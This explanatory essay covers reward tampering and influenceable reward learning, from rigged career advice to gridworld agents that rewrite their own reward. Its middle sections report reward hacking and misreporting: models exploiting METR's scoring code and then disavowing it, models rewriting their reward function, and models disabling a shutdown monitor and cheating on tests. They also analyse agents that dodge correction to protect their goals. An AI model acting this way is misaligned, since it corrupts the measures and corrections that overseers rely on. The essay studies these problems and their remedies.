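# When an agent's own actions can shift the signal that defines its objective

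## What it means for a signal to depend on the agent

Most machine learning systems are trained to improve a number, such as a game score, the accuracy of a forecast, a count of clicks or a person's rating of an answer. The *objective signal* is the number or verdict that training optimizes. The *evaluator* turns the system's behaviour into that signal, and it may be a program, another trained model, a person or a dataset of correct answers. Some evaluators stay the same whatever the system does, but in other cases the system's behaviour can alter the scoring program, the evidence that reaches the scorer, the tastes of the people who rate it, or the data on which engineers retrain it. It is then impossible to tell from a rising score alone whether the work has improved or the evaluator has only become more lenient.

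Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes a loop in which an *agent* (the learner) observes the *state* of its environment and picks an action at each time step. One step later, it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. Training uses experience to change the policy so that total reward increases. The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose reward counts towards that total. With a horizon of one step, an action that produces reward only later adds nothing to the total.

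Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, because reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's ability "to change arbitrarily". The agent may know exactly how its rewards are produced and still lack this control, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. But "arbitrarily" makes this a weak condition. An assistant cannot set its user's goodwill to any level it likes, so goodwill falls outside the agent by this rule, even though the assistant can certainly influence it.

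### A pupil and three ways of marking

Suppose a pupil's mark is the objective signal. In one school, an exam board prints the answer key before term starts and locks it away. In another, the key is in an open drawer, and the pupil could change it with a pencil. In a third, there is no key, and the essays are judged by a teacher who likes some pupils more than others.

In all of these schools, the mark depends on what the pupil writes, as it must to be useful for teaching. The schools differ in whether the pupil's actions can also affect the marking. The locked key gives an *independent signal*, where the score depends on what the agent achieves but the evaluator stays the same whatever the agent does. The open drawer and the charmable teacher give *influenceable signals*, where the agent's actions can change the evaluator or the information that reaches it.

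Reinforcement learning research has mostly assumed that an agent cannot tamper with its feedback. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this the secure feedback assumption, and they expected it to fail in important applications, especially where people provide the feedback. Their example is a hypothetical personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user addicted to games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings rise. They point out that reward has two easily confused roles, measuring whether the agent has done the task and providing the feedback it learns from. In a simulated game, one number can fill both roles. For the assistant, success depends on what the user would have wanted before any manipulation, while the feedback is whatever the user now reports.

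### Notation for the observed and the intended score

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the two quantities with one function and two settings of it. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ the scoring rule in force at that time, and $\Theta^*$ the rule the designers intend. Then

- the observed reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, the number the agent receives;
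- the intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta^*)$, the number it ought to receive.

Suppose the exam has ten questions and the pupil gets six right. Under the board's key, the observed and intended rewards are both 6. If the pupil writes their own answers into the key, the observed reward rises to 10 and the intended reward stays at 6. If the pupil had instead spent the time revising and got nine right, both rewards would be 9, so training on the observed reward favours changing the key over revising.

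The rule can change from one step to the next, with probabilities $P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta^*, S_t, A_t)$, where $A_t$ is the agent's action. The rule is independent only if nothing the agent does can shift those probabilities. Removing $A_t$ from the expression is not enough, because $S_t$ reflects earlier actions. For example, a teacher's grading today may depend on an apple the pupil gave last week. Formal definitions also distinguish between influence over the expected result and influence over only how fast the rule settles. An independent rule can still be wrong. If a locked answer key contains a misprint, $\Theta_t$ differs from $\Theta^*$ even though the pupil did nothing to cause it.

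An evaluator rarely sees the whole state, so Everitt and colleagues add an observation, $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$, in which $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the relevant facts appear to the evaluator. A pupil who writes their own name on a neighbour's exam script changes $\Theta^O_t$ without altering the answer key.

An agent's actions can therefore land in several places. The machine examples in this table are mostly hypothetical.

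| Where the action lands | The pupil | A learning system |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | rewrites the answer key | overwrites the program that computes its score |
| The rule's inputs | puts their name on a neighbour's script | exploits a GPS fault so that a self-driving car appears to have arrived |
| The rater | charms the teacher | fosters habits that make its user easier to please |
| The data for retraining | slips essays into the folder from which the teacher writes next year's marking guide | shapes the human feedback from which engineers train the next reward function |

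Charming a rater and doctoring a folder both change $\Theta$, but at different speeds. Doctoring the folder benefits the pupil only after the next marking guide comes out. If the horizon ends before then, the pupil's objective gives no reason to doctor the folder.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it is meant to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces the idea with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is a square and the person's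 fitness is a diamond. Physical activity is a circle with solid arrows to fitness and to a step count. A dotted arrow runs from the step count to the recommendation, because the system observes steps but not activity.

The pupil's diagram has a path that every school wants:

action → answers → mark

With the open drawer it has another:

action → answer key → mark

When the board locks the key away, it removes the arrow from the action to the key, so the second path no longer exists. The arrow from the key to the mark remains because the key still determines the mark.

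Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved what follows from this for diagrams with a single decision, which is enough to cover an agent choosing a whole policy at once. They say that there is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ when, for every best policy $\pi^*$ and given what the agent observes,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

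Here $U$ is the total reward, and $U_{X_d}$ is the total reward if $X$ took the value that some decision $d$ would give it while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. Comparing the two shows whether it would matter if the agent could use its decision to steer $X$ and nothing else. Their theorem is that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a reward.

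One half of the proof covers missing paths. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, no decision changes $X$. If no path leads from $X$ to the reward, changing $X$ doesn't change the reward. The two sides are equal in either case, so a missing path from action to $\Theta_t$ rules out the incentive, however capable the agent is. The other half shows only that a path permits an incentive. Given a path, some choice of numbers always makes the incentive real, but an actual system may have different numbers. For example, the teacher may not respond to charm, or the rule may already award everyone full marks, so that editing it gains nothing.

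An agent can have a formal incentive to influence its evaluator even when its effort is better spent elsewhere. Suppose a student can gain half a mark by spending an evening charming the teacher, or two marks by spending it on revision. The formal incentive exists because improving the teacher's opinion would raise the mark on its own, but the best policy is still to revise. It is therefore useful to reserve the term *incentive for influence* for cases where every policy that is best by the objective changes the evaluator.

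This analysis is only as reliable as the diagram it is based on. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues note that some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets players run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. Someone drawing a diagram of the game would naturally leave out an arrow from the controller to the scoring program, which would be a mistake because the bug lets moves change that program. The diagrams also don't show how strong one incentive is compared with another.

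### Gaming and tampering

*Gaming* means scoring well in a way nobody intended, without altering the evaluator. Amodei and colleagues trained an agent on the in-game score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, assuming that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles knocking them down, crashing and catching fire as it went. It scored about 20 percent higher than human players. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells this case alongside one from a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, where many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of pursuing the quest. The meaning of the points didn't change during training, but they were a poor measure of what the designers wanted.

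*Tampering* means improperly changing the evaluator, or the information it receives, so that the score rises. Some changes are proper, such as when a pupil gets an answer key corrected by reporting a misprint. To separate the two, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues have the designers state conditions under which they expect the rule to give the right result, such as that the agent leaves the source code alone and does not dodge corrections. Tampering is influence that breaks those conditions. One therefore cannot detect it from the mathematics of states and rewards alone, because someone has to specify which part of the world is the evaluator and what may legitimately be done to it. Kumar and colleagues concede that a precise definition is tricky even where the intuitions are clear.

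The line between exploiting a reward and tampering with its inputs blurs in the case of a robot claw trained on human judgments. People watched video clips of the claw and judged which looked closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Dharna and colleagues classify this as exploiting the reward, and the claw changed neither the raters' standards nor the camera. Everitt and colleagues, though, focus on the relation between the relevant facts and what the evaluator sees, and they treat placing a picture in front of a camera as input tampering. They also class input tampering as a kind of gaming, so the claw seems to fit both categories. The remedy at the time was to give the raters visual cues for depth, which corrected their information without changing the task.

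*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between an agent that shifts effort towards whatever a fixed evaluator measures and one that, without editing any code, makes its work harder to evaluate. The paper proves results about the first case but only offers conjectures about the second. Its title, like much of the field, uses "reward hacking" for both.

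### Ability, incentive and intention

An agent may be able to change its evaluator without training rewarding it for doing so. If a school marks by attendance, for example, a pupil who alters the answer key won't change their mark. An agent may also be unable to influence something that affects its reward. The pupil's mark might be higher if their primary school had been better, but they can't change that now. Everitt, Carey and colleagues separate the possibility of control (present only in the first case) from the usefulness of control (present only in the second), and their definition of an incentive requires both.

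An incentive to shift the signal describes what the best policies would do, and training may not find those policies. An agent that never shifts its signal during training is never rewarded for doing so. Agents can also generalise from behaviour that training rewarded to behaviour that it did not. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models were trained on increasingly gameable tasks. In well under one percent of trials, the models went on to rewrite their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. The review cautions that such a curriculum may not arise naturally. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also distinguishes exploits that a model learns during training from those it shows once in use.

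Whether an agent intends to shift a signal is a separate question from whether its actions do so. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome if some other action would serve the agent just as well, provided that action were also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have had no reason to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to collect it. But he would still have lit it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction was a side effect. The same test applies to two pupils who are both delightful in class. If both were guaranteed the teacher's goodwill and only one stopped bringing apples, that pupil was after the goodwill, while the other may simply be nice.

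Training can reward an agent for influencing its signal even when no one intends that influence. If a school keeps only its highest-scoring pupils each term, and its teachers mark cheerful pupils generously, then after a few terms the school will be full of cheerful pupils, even if none of them planned to get better marks that way. Training acts on policies in much the same way, by strengthening whatever behavior scored well.

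Ward and colleagues also give a version of their test that uses only the agent's behaviour. In CoinRun, a game about collecting a coin, experimenters put the coin directly in front of an agent that had always found it at the far end of the level. The agent still went to the far end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. The test can give the wrong answer, as it did with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, the test implies that the model had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive.

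*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that models from several developers exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or subverted the task setup, but disavowed such strategies when asked about them. The disavowals make it unlikely that the models misunderstood what they were asked to do, but the report does not establish that they intended to change how METR scored them. Testing that would require guaranteeing the high score in advance and seeing whether the cheating stopped.

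## A child who chooses which parent to ask about a career

Engineers often cannot write down the reward they want, so they have the system learn it from people. If the learning ends before the system starts to act, the system's actions cannot change the learned reward. But some systems keep learning their reward while they are trying to earn it, so the questions they ask can influence which reward they learn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study this situation using the example of a child who asks a parent for career advice.

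A child is unsure whether to value banking or medicine. The reward function $R_B$ rewards becoming a banker, and $R_D$ rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is the easier career, so a child who ends up with $R_B$ gets a reward of 10, while one who ends up with $R_D$ gets 1. The child asks either the mother ($M$) or the father ($F$), who answers "banker" ($B$) or "doctor" ($D$), and the child treats the answer as final. The possible histories are therefore $MB$, $MD$, $FB$ and $FD$. The child cannot bribe or mislead anyone, so its only influence over its evaluator is the choice of whom to ask.

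An *environment* $\mu$ fixes what each parent would answer, so $\mu_{BD}$ is the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child's beliefs about which world it lives in form a prior, $\xi$. The *learning process* $\rho$ gives the probability of each reward function once the history $h$ is complete. The child then follows the policy $\pi$ with the highest value:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h).$$

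The agent maximises its expected reward under whichever reward function it will have at the end. A policy can therefore do well either by collecting a lot of reward under a given reward function or by leading the agent to one that assigns high rewards.

### One learning rule under three beliefs

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so that the history merely gives evidence about those facts. Formally, there has to be some distribution $\eta$ that assigns reward functions to environments and satisfies, for every complete history,

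$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot push its expected result in any direction. Write $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$ for the average reward function after history $h$. (Averaging reward functions just means averaging what they pay.) The process is unriggable if, from every partial history $h_m$ onwards, the sum

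$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

comes out the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is *riggable*. Honest inquiry has the same property: if you already expect an investigation to make you more confident of something, you should be more confident of it now.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because averaging over everything the agent might observe gives back its original beliefs about the environment, which don't depend on what it does next. However, an unriggable process can still be influenceable. The class of the child's rule, "do what the parent you asked tells you", depends on what the child believes about its parents.

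| What the child believes | Asking the mother gives | Asking the father gives | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on either career | $R_B$ or $R_D$, even odds | $R_B$ or $R_D$, even odds | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent answers independently, with even odds | $R_B$ or $R_D$, even odds | $R_B$ or $R_D$, even odds | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | riggable |

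If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they favour, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child has nothing to learn by asking. It picks its own reward function by picking a parent, and it picks the one worth 10.

The case of independent parents needs a separate argument because the odds in the table are the same as for parents who agree. Suppose some $\eta$ did assign a reward function to each world, and consider $\mu_{BD}$, where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", so the child's choice of parent determines which reward function it learns. If the child hears "banker" from the mother, it is certain of $R_B$. Since $\mu_{BD}$ is still one of the worlds it might be in, $\eta$ must assign $R_B$ to that world. If the child instead hears "doctor" from the father,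 the same reasoning shows that $\eta$ must assign $R_D$ to $\mu_{BD}$. It can't assign both, so no such $\eta$ exists.

This also makes the balance fragile, because it depends on the child thinking the two kinds of disagreement exactly equally likely (Armstrong, 2021, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*). An agent can therefore make an unriggable process riggable just by learning more. If the child reads in the mother's diary that she has always admired bankers, the two kinds of disagreement are no longer equally likely, and the process becomes riggable. Parents who had agreed on an answer beforehand would not cause this problem, since anything the diary revealed about one would apply to the other.

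New abilities can have the same effect. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that lets users in when they supply the right password. Giving the bot the ability to ask users for their passwords does no harm. But if the bot can send messages, it can also send users the password, and its best policy is then to send it to everyone and let them all in.

The terminology varies a little. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "uninfluenceable" for a reward when no policy changes how people's own preferences evolve.

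### A chess player that plays to lose

Being unriggable does not stop an agent from inverting its objective. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess, with a coin flip determining its side. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays White and its reward function gives 1 if White wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays Black and its reward function gives 1 if White doesn't win. Before the flip, the agent can invert the reward functions without changing which side it will play.

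The agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward for a White win whether or not it inverts them. Because the expected result is the same either way, the process is unriggable. Yet the agent's best policy is to invert, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. Each reward function still occurs as often as the designers intended, but always when the agent is playing the wrong side.

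Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues also prove that the two properties are nearly equivalent. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one, on a suitable set of environments, with the same probabilities for every observation and the same average reward function after every history. A policy's value depends only on those two things, so the same policies are best in both processes.

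The case of the independent parents shows how the construction works. The new process assigns these reward functions to the four worlds:

| World | Reward function | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Both would say "banker" | $\frac{3}{2}R_B - \frac{1}{2}R_D$ | 14.5 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | $\frac{1}{2}R_B + \frac{1}{2}R_D$ | 5.5 |
| Mother "doctor", father "banker" | $\frac{1}{2}R_B + \frac{1}{2}R_D$ | 5.5 |
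| Both would say "doctor" | $\frac{3}{2}R_D - \frac{1}{2}R_B$ | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", the top two worlds remain, with equal odds. Their average is $R_B$, which yields 10. If she says "doctor", the bottom two remain, and they average to $R_D$, which yields 1. The father's answers work out the same way. Every reward function now depends only on the world, and the child has no reason to behave differently. But the reward functions include $1.5R_B - 0.5R_D$, a combination that neither parent ever recommended.

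For the chess player, the construction also needs extra environments. A real coin lands the same way whether or not the agent has inverted its reward. With only the heads and tails worlds, heads would have to mean both "White should win" and "White should lose". The proof avoids this contradiction by including worlds in which the coin would land heads if the agent did nothing and tails if it inverted its reward. The agent can never rule these worlds out, because it sees only one flip after one choice. The proof therefore works, and the agent still loses its games on purpose. The equivalence is useful for proving things about value and behaviour, but it is no reason to think that an unriggable process has learned what its designers wanted.

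### Giving up reward with certainty

Riggable processes can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every possible reward function. Suppose the child again knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother now costs 1 point under both reward functions. Asking the father is then better by a point, whichever career the child ought to value. The child still asks the mother, because that leaves it with $R_B$ and $10 - 1 = 9$ points, whereas asking the father leaves it with $R_D$ and 1 point.

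Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. The agent rejects a policy that is guaranteed to do better than the one it chooses, according to every reward function the process could produce. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does this.

A riggable process doesn't always lead the agent to sacrifice reward with certainty either. In the original story, the child gives up nothing by asking the mother. The paper's theorem is that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each reward function with another, so that any mixture of the old functions becomes the same mixture of the new ones, and leaves the rule for choosing among them unchanged.

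The proof gives a recipe for the relabelling. For the child with the predictable parents it produces these payments:

| | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for $R_B$ | 1 | 2 |
| Replacement for $R_D$ | −1 | 0 |

In both rows, asking the father scores one point more. But the mother's answer puts the child in the top row, where it gets 1, and the father's answer puts it in the bottom row, where it gets 0, so the child asks the mother. The recipe works for any riggable process because, at some point, two available actions must lead to different average reward functions, and a relabelling can make one of those functions give high rewards and the other low rewards. If all actions led to the same average function, the agent would compare them along a single row and choose the one with the larger number.

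For a designer, this means that good behaviour from a riggable process depends on the particular rewards involved. With different rewards, the same process could lead the agent to give up reward in order to change what it learns.

### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues offer a repair that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose a reward function is written on paper in an envelope. If the agent has to maximise the reward that somebody wrote there an hour ago, it can only find out what that reward is, but if it has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the paper itself. The repair is to have it maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still add its own note, but that note is no evidence of what would have been there otherwise.

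To apply this generally, the designers pick a default policy $\pi_0$. For each environment, they take the histories that the default would have produced and ask which reward functions the original process would have drawn from them:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

Only the environment and the default appear on the right, so what the agent actually does has no way in. If the default is to ask the mother, the child's reward function is whatever she would have said, even if the child never goes near her. (The same device appears in a reward function for a game of rocks and diamonds and in an oracle that forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.)

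The result depends heavily on the choice of default. If the default is to ask the father, he becomes the authority. If it is to ask nobody, and the original process stays evenly split until someone answers, then the repaired process stays evenly split forever. That makes it uninfluenceable, but the agent learns nothing from it. The agent must also be able to work out what would have happened if it had followed the default.

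Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic fix, which adds correction terms to the reward functions until the expected result no longer depends on the policy. This guarantees only unriggability and can produce objectives such as $\frac{3}{2}R - \frac{1}{2}R'$, which reward an agent for doing badly at $R'$.

### The career choice as a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues turned the career story into a game on a four-by-three grid to see how much these differences matter in practice. The agent starts with the father one square west, the mother two squares east, money one square north and a stethoscope one square south. The money is worth 10 under $R_B$, and the stethoscope is worth 1 under $R_D$. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1, and collecting either object ends the game. The first parent the agent visits settles its reward function. Until then, it has an even mixture of $R_B$ and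 $R_D$.

The researchers trained two agents by Q-learning, which estimates from trial and error how much each move is worth in each situation. The standard agent uses the original learning process. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The researchers repeated every set-up 1,000 times. In the table below, the nominal reward is the standard agent's expected reward under the reward function it ends up with, and the true reward uses the mother's answer.

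| What the agent believes | Standard agent's best policy | Nominal reward | True reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, even odds | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, even odds | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

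With the predictable parents, the standard agent makes a pointless trip. It can already predict the mother's answer, but its reward function becomes $R_B$ only after she has spoken. So it walks two squares east to hear her answer and then walks back, taking five turns where the counterfactual agent takes one. The standard agent sacrifices reward with certainty, since going straight to the money is better by 0.4 under both reward functions.

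When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent asks neither. Asking would fix its reward function at $R_D$ and leave it with less than 1 point. If it doesn't ask, it keeps the even mixture, under which it gets 5 points for the money, minus 0.1 for the turn. Under $R_D$, the reward function either parent would have given it, the money is worth nothing and it still loses the 0.1. I find this the most worrying of the results because it doesn't depend on treating the mother as the authority.

 

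With independent parents, the standard agent asks the father because he lives closer. This saves two turns and gives a nominal reward of 5.2, compared with the counterfactual agent's 5.0. But the parents disagree half the time, and the agent then fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. The gap between nominal and true reward depends on treating the mother as correct. If the designers had made the father the authority, the same behaviour would have earned the full 5.2. The agent's mistake is to choose which parent to ask by distance, without considering whose answer should count.

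### Correcting the process while it runs

A drawback of the counterfactual repair is that it ignores what the designers learn from watching the agent. Suppose they see it hoard money, realise that their instructions were bad and put a new note in the envelope. The agent's reward is still whatever the envelope would have contained if they had never turned the agent on, and in that world they would never have seen the hoarding. The new note therefore changes nothing, unless it reveals something they would have written anyway.

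Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. They write that a learning process that people can modify at run time will "almost certainly be riggable", so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". The same problem arises when people correct an agent in response to what it does, because its actions affect which corrections they make. Unless these effects cancel out, the expected reward function depends on the agent's policy.

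An uninfluenceable process can still learn the wrong thing. In an earlier post, *Reward function learning: the learning process*, Armstrong notes that "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so is taking career instructions from an infant who answers at random. He suggests that a little rigging may be worth accepting to gain other good qualities, and that researchers should work on measuring and controlling it.

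Even an agent with a fixed reward function can behave in the way the definitions were meant to exclude. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (Armstrong, 2020) gives the example of a medical AI that gets one reward for operating on a patient who consents and another for leaving alone a patient who refuses. If the reward for operating is higher, the AI gains by talking the patient into consenting. This isn't rigging in the formal sense, because the reward function never changes, but the patient is much like a parent whose child has pressed them for a convenient answer. Someone still has to specify which kinds of persuasion are acceptable.

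Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, leaves the goal open to correction and tries to remove the agent's reason to interfere. The agent gets the ability to refuse any update to its goal at no cost. Its reward for an action is then

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{I}(i = 1).$$

Here $a_0$ means taking action $a$ while refusing updates, and $a_1$ means taking the same action while accepting them. The term $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the expected total reward under the original goal $G$ after a refusal, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for accepting. The agent has a horizon of one step, so it maximizes only its immediate reward.

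Hudson illustrates the effect with an agent that must cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables the requests. If the designers only forbid refusal, the agent detours to press the button. If they reward it for accepting, it waits near the tile for a request. Under $R_C$, the agent values each route as though it could refuse, so pressing the button would only waste time, and the bonus then leads it to accept. Hudson proves that $R_C$ works for any goal that does not place value on which goal the agent has, with no loss of performance before the first request for an update.

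Hudson also tried the idea on language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time with the ordinary goal and 1 percent of the time with the transformed one. They still cheated in about 92 percent of cases, which is expected because the transformation protects people's ability to correct a goal but doesn't improve the goal itself.

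This does not refute the limit that Armstrong and colleagues describe. The agent's behaviour can still affect which corrections people send, so the process can still be riggable by their definition. But the child in their example rigs the process because it collects the reward of whichever function it ends up with, and Hudson's agent collects no such reward. The protection has gaps. The incentive against blocking updates disappears if the agent loses nothing by blocking them, and an agent may block them by accident or do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

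## An agent that can rewrite its own reward function

The child choosing between its parents could influence its reward function only through the questions it asked. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that can also edit the function directly. It moves around a small gridworld, pushing rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and at every time step it receives

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

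Each parameter $\theta$ is either +1 or −1. The designers intend +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts with these values reversed. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user sets both parameters correctly. Each parameter also has its own tile, and stepping on it flips that parameter's sign. The designers are relying on the agent not to avoid the user or step on the parameter tiles, so doing either would be tampering.

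A standard reinforcement learner maximises the rewards it will actually receive, $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_t$ stands for both parameters at time $t$. Its best policy is to get both parameters to +1 and then bring both rocks and diamonds to the goal area. One rock and one diamond there then give a reward of 2 per step, although the intended function would give 0.

The other designs differ in how the agent scores its plans.

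| Design | Reward function it uses to score a plan | Best policy in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whichever is in force at each future step | Sets both parameters to +1 and gathers everything |
| Current function, with foresight | The one in force now, allowing for the fact that later changes will alter its behaviour | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Current function, without foresight | The one in force now, as if it would also guide all later actions | Neither avoids the user nor touches the parameter tiles, and gathers diamonds |
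| Direct learning | Its best estimate of the intended function | Goes to the user at once, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The one that a harmless default policy would have led to | Gathers diamonds |

These are results about ideal planners, which Everitt and colleagues derived from causal influence diagrams without training any agents.

### Scoring plans with today's reward function

The idea of using the current function goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could change any part of their own source code. At step $k$ the agent simulates where a plan would lead and feeds the simulated states into the reward function it has now. The sum it maximises changes from

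$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\text{to}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

Flipping the diamond parameter no longer looks attractive, because the agent scores the plan with a function that still gives a diamond −1.

However, at the next step the agent will use whatever reward function it has then. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then spend several more pushing them out again. An agent with foresight predicts this and walks around the user to prevent the correction, because its current function counts removing the rocks as a loss. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would tend to protect their goals in this way. The tendency would be useful if the reward function were right and the danger were an accidental change to it, but here the agent is protecting a function that is wrong.

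An agent without foresight plans as though its current reward function would guide everything it does later, so it expects no loss from meeting the user. It walks over the user's tile, which lies directly below its starting point, and the correction takes effect. But the agent is only indifferent to being corrected, so if the designers had put the user in a far corner, it would have had no reason to go there and would have carried on collecting rocks.

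The training algorithm may affect whether an agent has foresight. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow it. SARSA uses the action that the agent actually takes next, so its estimates can reflect changes in the agent's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues cite earlier analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally produce agents without foresight, and that some variants of SARSA may produce agents with it.

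Both designs rely on assumptions about the reward function:

- It must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- It must score states of the world and not its own parameters. A function that paid the agent for having a particular setting of $\theta$ would bring the incentive to tamper straight back.
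- For an agent with foresight, changes to the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter its function to see how the user reacts, and learn something useful from the reaction.

The foresighted agent would have much the same reason to dodge the user if its goal did not involve rocks. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that a capable agent with almost any goal it regards as settled does better when people are less likely to override that goal. The agent could achieve this without attacking anyone, by making itself indispensable or influencing the people in charge. The argument assumes that the agent sees no corrective value in being overridden. If the agent is unsure of its goal, it can learn from being corrected, and deferring to people may be its best policy.

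### Learning what the user meant

A direct learner is uncertain in this way. It maximises expected reward under the intended function $\Theta^*$, which it never observes, and treats the user's actions as evidence about $\Theta^*$. Suppose it starts with even odds that the user wants diamonds or rocks. Bringing in a diamond then has an expected reward of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$. The agent can learn which object is worth 1 by visiting a trustworthy user, so it does that first. Stepping on a parameter tile would change a number in a program but reveal nothing about what the user wants, so the agent gains nothing by it.

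This depends on how the agent interprets the evidence. The agent never sees the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how reliable the user's messages are. The designers have to specify that in advance. If they specify that the user is right nine times out of ten, hearing "diamonds" raises the value of a diamond to $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If they mistakenly specify that the user's messages are coin flips, the agent ignores a genuine correction. One proposal is to assume that the user acts more or less rationally in pursuit of the task. But messages that the agent has corrupted may not fit that assumption, so the agent may misread them.

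Everitt and colleagues prove that, under assumptions much like those above, a direct learner's only possible incentive to influence the user's messages is to make them more informative. This incentive is usually desirable, but it could still lead the learner to interrogate the user forcefully.

A direct learner has to include future learning in the value of each plan, which can take a lot of computation. Programmers can easily build an agent without foresight by mistake if they have it form its best guess from the data so far and then score its plans with that guess. Such an agent assigns no value to visiting the user because it doesn't count what it would learn by doing so.

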